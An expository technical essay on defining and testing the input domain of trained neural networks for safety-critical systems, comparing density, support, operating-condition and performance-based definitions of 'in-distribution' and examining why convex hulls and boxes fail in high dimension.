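# Defining the Input Domain of a Learned Model Without Distributional or Generative Assumptions

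## What it means to give a learned model a domain

The domain of a learned model is the set of inputs on which a stated claim about the model should hold. The claim may concern its accuracy, the size of its errors, or the safety of a machine that acts on its outputs. Programmers have long written down such sets for ordinary software, often in a single line, but trained neural networks usually come without one. Engineers who want to put a network into an aircraft or a car therefore have to work out the domain themselves. The common approach is to treat the training data as draws from a probability distribution, estimate that distribution, and accept inputs that are likely under it. Other researchers try to assume less about the distribution, or nothing at all, but they then have to assume more about something else, usually distances between inputs, the scale at which to look at the data, or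 the model.

The domain of a square-root routine is easy to define. In *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Yang and Rinard specify the routine with a precondition, which an input must satisfy before the routine runs, and a postcondition, which the output must then satisfy. The precondition is x ≥ 0. The postcondition is that f(x) ≥ 0 and that f(x)² lies between (1 − ε)x and (1 + ε)x, for some small tolerance ε. Checking whether an input is in the domain takes one comparison and doesn't require judging whether the input resembles the test data.

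The definition of an image classifier does not separate the inputs it is meant to handle from all the others. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a neural network as a function from Rⁿ to Rᵐ, which takes any list of n numbers and returns m numbers. For a colour image 224 pixels on a side, n is 150,528, and the network carries out the same multiplications and additions whether those numbers come from a camera or a random-number generator. *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) observes that a classifier assigns a category to every image, however little it resembles the training data, and that unfamiliar data triggers no clear failure in such programs.

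A classifier's confidence is not a reliable test of whether an input is in its domain. The classifier computes a score for each category, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. People read the largest of these as a confidence. But softmax only compares the listed categories with one another, so the confidence can be high when the image shows nothing on the list, as long as one category scores well above the rest. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to produce images that no person could recognise but that networks of the time labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence, including white-noise static labelled as a lion.

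*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for one very common family of networks, inputs that get confident predictions far from the training data can be found without a clever search. A ReLU network, whose units output the larger of zero and their input, splits the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every score changes linearly with the input. A straight line away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each score then changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others keeps growing, and the confidence tends to 100%. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no region gives two categories identical slopes and that inputs can grow without limit. When inputs are unbounded in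 this way, a threshold on confidence cannot mark the boundary of the network's domain. Pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly cover images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, and the evidence for images is experimental.

Writing the boundary by hand is hard for the same reason that people train networks. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on runway detection in landing images, remark that in most cases engineers use machine learning because they cannot specify the operational domain well. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider a formal specification of a task that mimics human perception very hard to write, perhaps impossible. However, a domain requires less than a full specification, because it has to pick out the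 inputs but not the right output for each.

### From a definition to a test

A definition of D is executable if it has a membership test, which is a procedure that takes an input, always terminates, and reports whether the input lies in D. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) gives an example in which the software must output *validity=True* when the model's inputs lie within the declared operating conditions and *validity=False* otherwise. Each input is a window of 25 time steps, two per second, with 14 flight parameters per step, so the test's rules apply to 350 numbers.

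Such a test can make two kinds of error. A false exclusion rejects an input that belongs to the domain, and a false inclusion accepts one that does not. In the helicopter, a false exclusion would temporarily withhold a usable weight estimate, while a false inclusion would pass on an unsupported estimate marked as valid. Either error rate alone is not very informative, because a test can avoid all false inclusions by rejecting every input, or all false exclusions by accepting every input.

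Some false inclusions come from a missing variable rather than a badly placed boundary. The *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a "novelty" as an input that lies inside the declared conditions but would have fallen outside them if the engineers had described it with at least one more parameter. If engineers declare ranges for altitude and speed but forget icing, tightening those two ranges will not repair the test, because it still doesn't check for icing.

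An exact definition of a domain does not necessarily provide a way to check whether an input belongs to it. Yang and Rinard consider a network that estimates a camera's sideways offset, between −40 and 40 units, and its viewing angle, between −60° and 60°, from a picture of a road. They define the feasible inputs as all images that some state of the world in that range could produce. The range contains infinitely many states, so a program cannot test them one by one. Instead, Yang and Rinard divide the range into finitely many tiles, compute the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within each tile, and accept an image if it fits the limits of at least one tile. This check never rejects a feasible image, because each tile's limits enclose every image the tile can produce. It can, however, accept an infeasible image, since an image may fit the limits pixel by pixel and still match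 no possible view of the road.

A usable definition must also give the same verdict each time, which is less trivial than it sounds when a computer builds the domain from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, make repeatability a design goal. Around each recorded sample they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ that equals 1 at the sample and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these into one score,

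α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)),

and accept x when α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. One very close sample is enough for a high score, and moderately close ones add up: two samples that contribute 0.5 each give 0.75. Shuffling the samples leaves the domain unchanged, at least in exact arithmetic. Christensen and colleagues reject neural-network representations of the domain partly because those do depend on the order of the data, which could leave a certifying authority with two domains for one aircraft.

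People also have to be able to inspect the definition. With a score like α, an assessor who doubts an acceptance can look up which recorded samples contributed most to it. The definition has to name the claim it serves, because an exclusion can be judged false only relative to a stated claim. A hazy picture of a runway may belong to the domain of "the network finds the runway" but fall outside the domain of "the network places the runway's corners within two pixels".

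### Twelve points on a circle

A very small data set is enough to make definitions disagree. Take twelve training inputs, each a pair of numbers, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the origin: the first at (1, 0), the next 30° further round, and so on. Add three test inputs:

- the centre, (0, 0);
- the point on the circle at 15°, halfway between two samples, at about (0.966, 0.259);
- the point (1.2, 0), at radius 1.2, directly outward from the first sample.

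Suppose each pair gives the east and north components of a compass heading, from a sensor that reports an arrow of length 1 whenever it works. We would then want to exclude the centre, because an arrow of length zero has no direction. A model trained to turn headings into rudder commands would still return a command for it, even though every training sample is one unit away. The centre is also the exact average of the twelve samples, so an input can equal the average of the training data without resembling any of the samples.

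Calling an input "a full unit away" requires a metric, a rule that assigns a distance to every pair of inputs. The distance is zero only between identical inputs, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the length of a detour through a third input. On the circle, ordinary straight-line distance works. For images, a common choice is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. By this measure, the distance between a photograph of a striped shirt and the same photograph shifted sideways by one pixel can be large, though a person would hardly notice the change. Any definition of a domain by distance therefore includes the metric as an assumption.

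We can picture a probability distribution as a kilogram of sand spread over the plane. The distribution gives the amount of sand in each region, and the density at a point is the depth of the sand there. The support is the ground that the sand covers, however thinly, or more exactly the smallest closed set that carries all of it. If the whole kilogram lies along the circle, which has no width, each arc still holds a definite share of the sand and the support is the circle, but the sand has no finite depth anywhere on it. A distribution on a curve therefore has a support but no density in the surrounding plane. This matters because many kinds of data may lie on thin, curved sets inside a much larger space.

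A generative model is trained to produce inputs like the training data, or to assign likelihoods to inputs. A good one trained on the twelve samples would produce new points along the circle.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a system should function safely, such as daylight, a dry road and a speed below 60 km/h. People specify these conditions rather than deriving them from data. The term comes from automated driving. Guidance from the University of York adopts the definition in the industry standard SAE J3016 and ties three claims to it: the vehicle operates safely within the conditions, it detects when they no longer hold, and it then reaches a safe state. EASA applies the idea to single learned components and allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. Christensen and colleagues give the example of a car's tightest possible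 turn, which depends on its speed. Because these conditions describe the operating environment and not pixel values, someone has to translate them into conditions on the model's input. Dario and colleagues point out that the boundary of the ODD and the boundary on the input do not always match. Researchers also disagree over what "in-distribution" means.

### Four ways to assume less about the distribution

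Many guarantees about learning algorithms hold only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Seshia and colleagues treat this condition as a specification in its own right, which needs a probabilistic language. A computer can't check it on a single input, as it could check x ≥ 0, because it is impossible to tell from one image which distribution the image came from. This is a practical reason to look for definitions that depend less on the distribution, but "no distributional assumption" can mean four things, each stronger than the one before.

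In the weakest sense, avoiding distributional assumptions means assuming no parametric density, such as a Gaussian, whose formula has a few constants to fit to the data. This still allows flexible density estimates. A kernel density estimate places a small mound on every sample and averages the mounds, and the domain is the set of inputs where the average exceeds a chosen level. This method replaces the assumption about the distribution's shape with a choice of how wide to make the mounds. Narrow mounds split the domain into separate regions around single samples, while wide ones extend it across the gaps between them.

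Avoiding generative models altogether is a stricter requirement. It rules out neural networks trained to imitate data, and also kernel density estimates, because they assign likelihoods to inputs. Hein and colleagues cite reports that generative models can give confident density estimates for inputs outside the class they should model. Christensen and colleagues argue that a learned detector leads to a regress, because it must itself be trained and assured, and would need another ODD to define where it works. They acknowledge that their own score α is closely related to a kernel density estimate with varying widths when the bells barely overlap. Still, α is a number between 0 and 1 that is not claimed to be a likelihood, and the choices that need justification are instead the metric and the width of each bell.

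A third position keeps probability but assumes only that the samples are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of them would have been equally probable. This assumption doesn't restrict the shape of the data, but it is enough to control one of the two errors. Suppose an engineer sets aside 99 inputs known to belong to the domain, computes a fixed membership score for each, and rejects any new input that scores below the fifth lowest. If a new input from the domain is exchangeable with those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ties aside). The test therefore has a 5/100 probability of wrongly rejecting it. This method is called split-conformal calibration, and Christensen and colleagues use it to set ζ from a declared limit on false exclusions. The result is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any data distribution. It can fail if the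 engineer records the 99 inputs in summer and the system runs in winter, because the new inputs are then no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The method also doesn't limit false inclusions. Limiting them would require samples that represent everything outside the domain, which Xu-Darme and colleagues consider impossible to obtain for images.

The strictest reading uses no probability. The domain is a set, such as x ≥ 0, the tiles for the road images, or all points within a fixed radius of some training sample. Claims about such a domain take the form "for every input in D". A statement such as "the test rejects 5% of good inputs" has no meaning here, because nothing specifies how often each good input occurs. The domain also can't be defined as a support, because only a distribution has one. An ODD made up of ranges doesn't necessarily belong in this group, since EASA's definition asks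 for the range *and distribution* of the operating parameters. Even a handwritten domain can therefore involve probability. A definition that avoids probability still depends on geometry, because someone has to choose the metric and decide how far from a sample the claim should hold.

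## Five meanings of "in-distribution"

When researchers describe an input as in-distribution, they may mean any of five things:

- Source: the input came from the same random process as the training data.
- Density: the training distribution has a density above some threshold at that input.
- Support: the input lies in the support of the training distribution.
- Operating conditions: the input arose under the conditions that people specified for the system.
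- Performance: this particular model's output for the input is good enough.

An ordinary daylight picture of a runway would usually count as in-distribution for a runway detector in all five senses. More unusual inputs can be in-distribution in some senses but not others, so a monitor that works perfectly in one sense can do badly in another.

### Where the input came from

The source meaning is the literal one, but it concerns an input's history rather than its content. Suppose the heading sensor that supplied the twelve points on the circle jams and reports (1, 0) whatever the ship's heading. The jammed readings do not come from the process that produced the training data, yet each equals the first training sample exactly. A membership test receives only the two numbers, so it must return the same result for a jammed reading as for a genuine one. A hundred identical readings in a row would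 suggest a fault, but that is evidence about the sequence, not about any single reading.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) report finding no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work, and they supply one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors. Their definition compares two distributions over pairs of inputs and labels. The second is OOD relative to the first if, for every δ below 1, some region holds more than δ of the second's probability and none of the first's. Pictures of cars are OOD relative to a set of labelled animal pictures, because a car picture with the label "car" has no probability under the animal distribution.

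This definition is strict. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 2, are not OOD relative to each other, because any interval with positive probability under one also has positive probability under the other. This holds even though the second has about 3,000 times the density of the first at the value 5. The definition also doesn't apply to single inputs. For those, the benchmark uses the classifier's list of labels, so a blurry image of a dog is in-distribution for a classifier with a "dog" category, and an image of a mountain is OOD for a classifier without a "mountain" category.

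In the ETH Zürich master's thesis *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) imagines a runway photograph with an eagle in the top left corner. No training picture contained an eagle, so the training process could not have produced this one, but we would still expect the model to handle it well. Valentin argues that, without a lot of human judgement or very large data sets, it is extremely hard to define in terms of pixels which pictures are "close enough" to the training data.

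### Density depends on how we record the data

The density meaning does determine whether each input is in the domain. The domain is the set of x with p(x) > λ, where p is the density of the training distribution, and an engineer might choose λ so that the domain holds 95% of the probability. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many sets hold 95% of a distribution. A density threshold picks the one with the least volume, and volume depends on the units and coordinates in which we record the data.

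Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with a side x between 0 and 1 metre, every length being equally likely. The density of x is 1 throughout, so a density threshold accepts either all the tiles or none. If we record the area y = x² instead, the probability that the area is at most y is √y, and differentiating this gives the density, 1/(2√y). It falls from 5 at y = 0.01 to 0.5 at y = 1, so a threshold that keeps 95% of the tiles rejects those with sides longer than 95 cm. If we record the natural logarithm of the side, the density at each tile equals its side length in metres, and a threshold that keeps 95% rejects the tiles with sides shorter than 5 cm. The tiles are the same in all three cases, and so is the support, which contains every tile with a side up to 1 metre (leaving aside the tile of side zero, which has no logarithm).

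An invertible change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches volume there. For a strictly positive density on a convex space, Le Lan and Dinh construct a change of coordinates that alters only one coordinate and gives the points almost any chosen positive densities. In two or more dimensions, they can also swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. They map the data to a uniform distribution, rotate a small disc so that the two points trade places, with the rotation fading to nothing at the disc's edge, and then undo the mapping. So an engineer who knows that a representation follows a standard Gaussian still does not know which inputs are normal.

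Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely scramble inputs this way on purpose, but film, image sensors and downsampling all transform a scene before the model receives it, and nobody chose those transformations to suit a density threshold. Their example with ordinary pixel values needs no scrambling. Near-black pixels fill a cube of colour values 10 units on a side, and a few white pixels fill a cube 1 unit on a side. The black cube has 1,000 times the volume, so white pixels can be about a thousand times rarer and still have the same density. The density threshold rejects a particular dark grey, although a person looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies.

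Le Lan and Dinh conclude that, given unlimited data, a verdict should stay the same under any continuous invertible change of coordinates. This principle is so demanding that straight-line distance fails it too. Replacing a tile's side length with its square changes which tiles are near each other, so a domain made of balls around training samples would also change. Distance and density both depend on a choice of coordinates that someone has to defend, so the argument gives no reason to prefer distance to density.

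### The densest point can be the least typical

Density also conflicts with intuition in fixed coordinates. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, or about 1,000. The distance is therefore about √1000 ≈ 31.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The density is highest at the origin, where it is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall within 25 units of the origin, because that region has very little volume compared with the space further out.

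Every density threshold that accepts anything accepts the origin. Like the centre of the circle of headings, it resembles none of the data.

### Foreign images with higher likelihood

This problem appeared in practice in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018), which trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and then tested it on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 amounts to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the density was therefore higher at a house number by a factor of about 2^3,300. A threshold on this density would reject the CIFAR-10 images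 before the house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same result with two other kinds of generative model, and with handwritten digits given to models trained on pictures of clothing. They could not avoid it by stopping the training early. The result was not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers.

Researchers disagreed about the cause. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models like Glow learn both correlations between neighbouring pixels and transformations that would suit almost any images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reproduces the failure with a plain multivariate Gaussian, so the failure does not require a deep network. With the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, for example,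 foreign data with the same centre but half the spread lies about 15.8 units from the origin, where the density is about 10¹⁶³ times higher than at the Gaussian's own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues likewise traced part of the gap to the means and variances of the two image collections.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to errors in the models' density estimates. They also prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which foreign distributions matter. Le Lan and Dinh hold that the failures would remain even with a perfect model, and they trace the disagreement to the assumption that the two collections have supports that do not overlap. Under that assumption, a perfect model gives the foreign images a density of zero, so any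 high value must be an error. But adding even slight Gaussian noise to either collection makes its density positive everywhere. The supports then overlap, and a perfect model need not give the foreign images a density of zero.

Both explanations can be true. The models may well have estimated density badly, but better estimates would not make density a sound definition. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that, among generative models trained on celebrity faces, those that fitted faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. They also fitted Gaussians to a network's internal representation of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse.

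### Typicality and likelihood ratios

One reply was to stop looking for high density and look for *usual* density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes to accept inputs in the typical set, where the logarithm of the density is close to its average over the distribution. For N inputs taken together, the condition is

|H + (1/N) Σ log p(xₙ)| ≤ ε,

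where H, the entropy, is minus the average log density and ε is a tolerance. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian this accepts a thin shell at radius 31.6 and rejects the origin, as we would want.

When applied to one input at a time, however, the test uses only one number. The point with 31.6 in its first coordinate and 0 in the other 999 lies on the shell, so it passes, although its first coordinate is more than 31 standard deviations from the mean and no sample will ever look like it. The typicality paper reports that results for the same pair of data sets vary drastically between generative models. Changes of coordinates also remain a problem. Le Lan and Dinh note that if we map the data to a uniform distribution, every input has the same density and the typicality test accepts them all.

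Likelihood ratios solve the coordinate problem. They score an input by p(x)/q(x), where q is a background distribution that describes how anomalies arise. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. However, someone has to specify q, and that is an explicit guess about inputs the system has not yet received. An ordinary density threshold makes such a guess implicitly, because it is the special case in which q is uniform in the chosen coordinates.

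Li and colleagues show how much depends on this guess with a small example. The familiar data follows a bell curve centred on 0 and the foreign data one centred on 2, both of width 1. Suppose we model the familiar data with a bell curve centred on μ and reject inputs of low density. The model fits the familiar data best at μ = 0, but it detects foreign inputs best as μ goes to minus infinity. This is because a curve centred far to the left gives larger values lower density, and larger values are more likely to be foreign. The curve centred on 0 rejects −3 as readily as 3, though the foreign source hardly ever produces −3. If the foreign data had been centred on −2 instead, the far-left curve would have ranked the inputs almost exactly backwards.

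### Supports and operating conditions

The support passes the coordinate test and involves no threshold, but it can include too much or too little. The support of a Gaussian is the whole space, so it excludes nothing, and the same is true of the images above when the data is noisy. When the data lies on a thin set, the support can exclude too much. If we round the coordinates of the halfway point at 15° to three decimals, their squares add up to 1.0002, so the rounded point is off the circle and outside the support. A navigation system should not reject a heading because of rounding. We therefore need a tolerance around the support, which requires a metric.

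The support also doesn't reflect how common an input is. If one training image in a billion shows a runway under volcanic ash, the support includes some such images, no matter how poorly the model handles them.

People who specify operating conditions can leave out the ash deliberately. They can also include conditions that the training data happens to lack, which the meanings tied to the training distribution don't allow. Valentin raises two objections to descriptions such as "all runway pictures on approach, with a clear sky, the sun at least 20 minutes from dusk or dawn and an altitude between 300 and 3,000 feet". The first is that one can always add another property, and it isn't clear when to stop. The second is that even a precise description guarantees little about the model, since no finite training set covers everything that fits it.

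In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that a domain described in human terms, such as road layouts, weather and road users, differs fundamentally from the domain of a network that works on arrays of numbers. They give the example of a piece of street art on a building that the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. A more serious case is the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of her path each time. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog and rain, are not necessarily the ones that are hard for a network.

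Ryan and McDermid think that tightening the human description or collecting more data will at best fill a few gaps, and may give false confidence. They would keep the human description for designing the system, then probe the trained model to find out where it actually works. They are unsure how feasible this is.

These objections count more against using operating conditions to predict where the model works than against using them to specify where it must work. If an airline needs to land in light rain and the model fails in light rain, we should call that a defect of the model rather than redefine the domain to exclude light rain.

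### Reading the domain off the model

Many OOD detectors do use values computed inside the trained model. Some measure how far an input's features, the numbers in one of the network's last layers, lie from the features of the training data. Others use the logits, the scores for each category before softmax, and treat an uncertain classification as a sign of an OOD input. Li and colleagues argue that both kinds address the wrong question. Feature methods test whether the network's representation is unusual, and logit methods test whether the choice among the network's labels is uncertain, but neither tests whether the input came from a different distribution.

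Their clearest experiment uses a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Training did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The researchers measured detection by the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random image from outside the training categories a higher anomaly score than a random image from within them. A standard feature-distance method reached 0.537 on the dogs, where chance is 0.5.

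To test how much of this better detectors could fix, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, which no real detector could do in advance. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's error stayed above 5% on one difficult set of foreign images. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot. Irrelevant features also hurt detection. Using only the most informative feature directions raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one foreign data set made detection worse on others.

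The logit methods failed on both familiar and foreign images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate even though the images come from the training distribution. The methods separated these photographs from foreign images with an AUROC of only around 0.6. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones, averaged over 14 networks and several logit scores.

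The obvious repairs did not remove the problem. Training a network to be uncertain on a sample of outliers improved most detection scores but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%. Adding an "other" category worked only for foreign inputs like the ones in training. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice. Measuring the uncertainty that comes from limited data has a more basic flaw, because that uncertainty shrinks towards zero as familiar data accumulates, even though foreign inputs still occur.

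Li and colleagues want methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Their formula for this probability requires the density of out-of-distribution inputs, p(x|OOD), which they accept is often unrealistic to know in advance. The question they call right therefore needs more assumptions about distributions than the ones they criticize.

It is also unclear whether a safety engineer should want the answer. One test used a language model trained to label sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. At the 95% threshold, the detectors accepted more than 95% of the pairs from SNLI, a different collection with the same labels. Every accepted pair is a false inclusion in the source sense, but in the performance sense it is a mistake only if the model labels it wrongly.

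### Judging a domain by the model's errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the performance meaning precise. Let f be the model and Ω(x) the correct answer for x. The scope of the model is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

the set of inputs it gets right. A perfect monitor accepts these inputs and rejects all others. A retrained network has a different scope, even if the task and the training data stay the same.

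Guérin and colleagues show on CIFAR-10 that an image's familiarity doesn't determine whether a network classifies it correctly. Their network misclassifies an unaltered test picture of a frog, which is as familiar as a test image can be. It still labels a picture of a cat "cat" when the brightness is multiplied by 4, although the result looks nothing like the training data. Accuracy falls gradually as brightness increases, from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4, with no obvious point at which the images leave the distribution. One could call a *set* of images OOD once accuracy on it drops below a chosen level, but that definition would again not apply to a single image.

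They then asked how many of a network's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They took three image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine foreign or altered sets: three with new categories, three with changes such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to cause errors. Testing two networks gave 54 scenarios. Because the researchers knew which set each image belonged to, they could simulate a detector that always separates familiar images from the others. Even with new categories, where every foreign input is an error by definition, this detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario. It did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

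The 93% figure probably makes OOD detection look more useful than it is, because it depends on how many foreign images the test contains. A network with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images, and a perfect OOD detector catches none of them. If the test adds 10,000 foreign images, all of which count as errors, the detector catches 10,000 errors out of 10,630, or 94%. If it adds only 100, the detector catches 100 out of 730, or 14%. In a system that rarely receives foreign inputs, most errors may be on familiar ones.

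The choice of meaning also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across the 54 scenarios and found that the rankings changed when they counted the errors each monitor caught instead of the foreign images it caught. The choice also affects how to build a monitor. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and an engineer who defines the domain by familiarity would include those images as examples of normal input. One simple monitor draws boxes around the training features. Leaving out misclassified training images raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its rejections that were justified. The gain was small but consistent across the scenarios.

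A single correct answer is weak evidence that a model can be relied on. A broken classifier that always outputs "cat" is correct on every picture of a cat, so all of those pictures are in its scope. Valentin avoids this by defining the domain through a family of models, trained with different random seeds, data samples or architectures. An input is in-distribution if a true answer exists, the models' uncertainty estimates are very likely to be well calibrated, and the models' predictions are close to one another. The runway with the eagle can meet these conditions, but a picture of a cat does not because it has no correct approach angle.

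The calibration condition reintroduces probability. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the ranges given with 90% confidence contain the true value. This is a property of a group of inputs, so applying it to a single input requires deciding which others to group with it.

The most serious objection to any performance definition is that applying it requires the correct answer, which nobody has at run time. If a computer could evaluate Ω(x) for a new image, the network would be unnecessary. D_f is therefore defined exactly, but we can test whether an input belongs to it only for tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, such as computing square roots, and not for tasks such as estimating an aircraft's position from a photograph.

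Guérin and colleagues have a partial answer, because they propose the scope as a standard for evaluating monitors, not as a monitor. Engineers have labels for their test images, so before deployment they can count the errors a monitor catches. The monitor must still judge each input by some other property, such as its distance from the training data, and the count holds for new inputs only if they resemble the test images.

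In Valentin's definition, agreement between models is the one condition that a computer can check without labels. Strong disagreement is good evidence that at least some of the models are wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Valentin gives the example of linear models, which reach nearly the same solution every time they are trained and so agree arbitrarily far from the data. Models that give the same default answer to unfamiliar inputs also agree. Valentin suggests making the models as different as possible, for instance by combining networks with different kinds of layers, and conjectures, without proof, that their agreement would then be strong evidence that they are right.

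## Why high dimension makes a domain hard to write down

A monitor that cannot check the model's answer has to assess an input by where it lies relative to the training data. Several simple rules for this are at least usable when inputs have two or three coordinates, but with the thousands of coordinates in an image, some of these rules accept almost every input and others accept almost none.

### Boxes and convex hulls

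The simplest rule is a box. The engineer records the lowest and highest training value of each coordinate, and the test accepts any input whose coordinates all lie within those ranges. For the twelve points on the circle, the box is the square from −1 to 1 in both directions. It excludes (1.2, 0) but contains the centre and the corner (1, 1), which is 1.41 units from the centre.

The corners of a box take up a larger share of its volume as the dimension grows. A disc that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it, but a ball that touches all the sides of a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.25%. In a large collection of photographs, almost every pixel is nearly black in some picture and nearly white in another, so a box defined by each pixel's observed range contains nearly every possible image. Almost all of these images are static, because pixels drawn at random hardly ever form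 a meaningful picture, as Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) note in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*.

The convex hull is a tighter shape. It consists of all weighted averages of the training samples, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In two dimensions it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the samples. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) presents the hull as a way to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, but notes that constructing it becomes impractical in high dimension. Testing whether an input is in the hull doesn't require constructing it, however. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) explain in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that a linear programme, a standard and fairly fast kind of optimisation, can search for a weighted average of this kind that equals the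 new input. The input is in the hull exactly when one exists.

On the circle, the hull is a regular twelve-sided polygon. The centre, the input we most wanted to exclude, is inside the hull because it is the average of the samples. The point at 15° is outside because it is 1 unit from the origin and the nearest edge passes 0.966 units from it. Every other genuine heading is also outside, except the twelve samples, although we wanted to include them all. Adding a tolerance of 0.035 around the polygon would include the headings, but no addition to the hull can exclude the centre.

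### New samples fall outside the hull

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation if the input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation otherwise. They claim that interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions with any realistic amount of data.

A symmetry argument helps explain why. A new sample lies outside the convex hull of N old ones exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all N + 1. If the samples are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be a corner, so the probability that the new one falls outside equals the expected fraction of samples that are corners. In high dimension, almost every sample is a corner because it is extreme in some direction.

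Balestriero and colleagues quote a 1988 result by Bárány and Füredi for samples spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, a new sample almost certainly falls inside the hull of N existing samples if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is below it. With d = 100 the threshold is about 10¹³ samples. This is far too low, because the original theorem is about when any of the samples first falls inside the hull of the others. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) proves that for large d the hull fills a share e⁻ˣ of the ball when N is about (d/2x)^(d/2). Filling half of a 100-dimensional ball therefore takes roughly 10⁹³ samples, and with 10¹³ the hull fills about a trillionth of it, so the case against the hull is stronger than the quoted version suggests.

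The number depends on the distribution. Bonnet and colleagues report that when the coordinates are independent and bounded, the hull starts to fill its box at only about cᵈ samples, for some constant c. Zhao, Tong and Huang (2024), in *On the Expected Number of Facets for the Convex Hull of Samples*, study distributions that look the same in every direction, and work out how many samples are enough for a new one to fall inside almost surely:

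- If the probability of a sample beyond distance x falls like x⁻ᵏ, it is enough for N to be much larger than cᵈ/d^(3/2), where c depends on k. For k = 2, c is 4, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ at d = 30.
- For a Gaussian, the sufficient number grows faster than any cᵈ but more slowly than exp(d²).
- For a uniform ball, it grows like exp(c′d² log d), for some constant c′.

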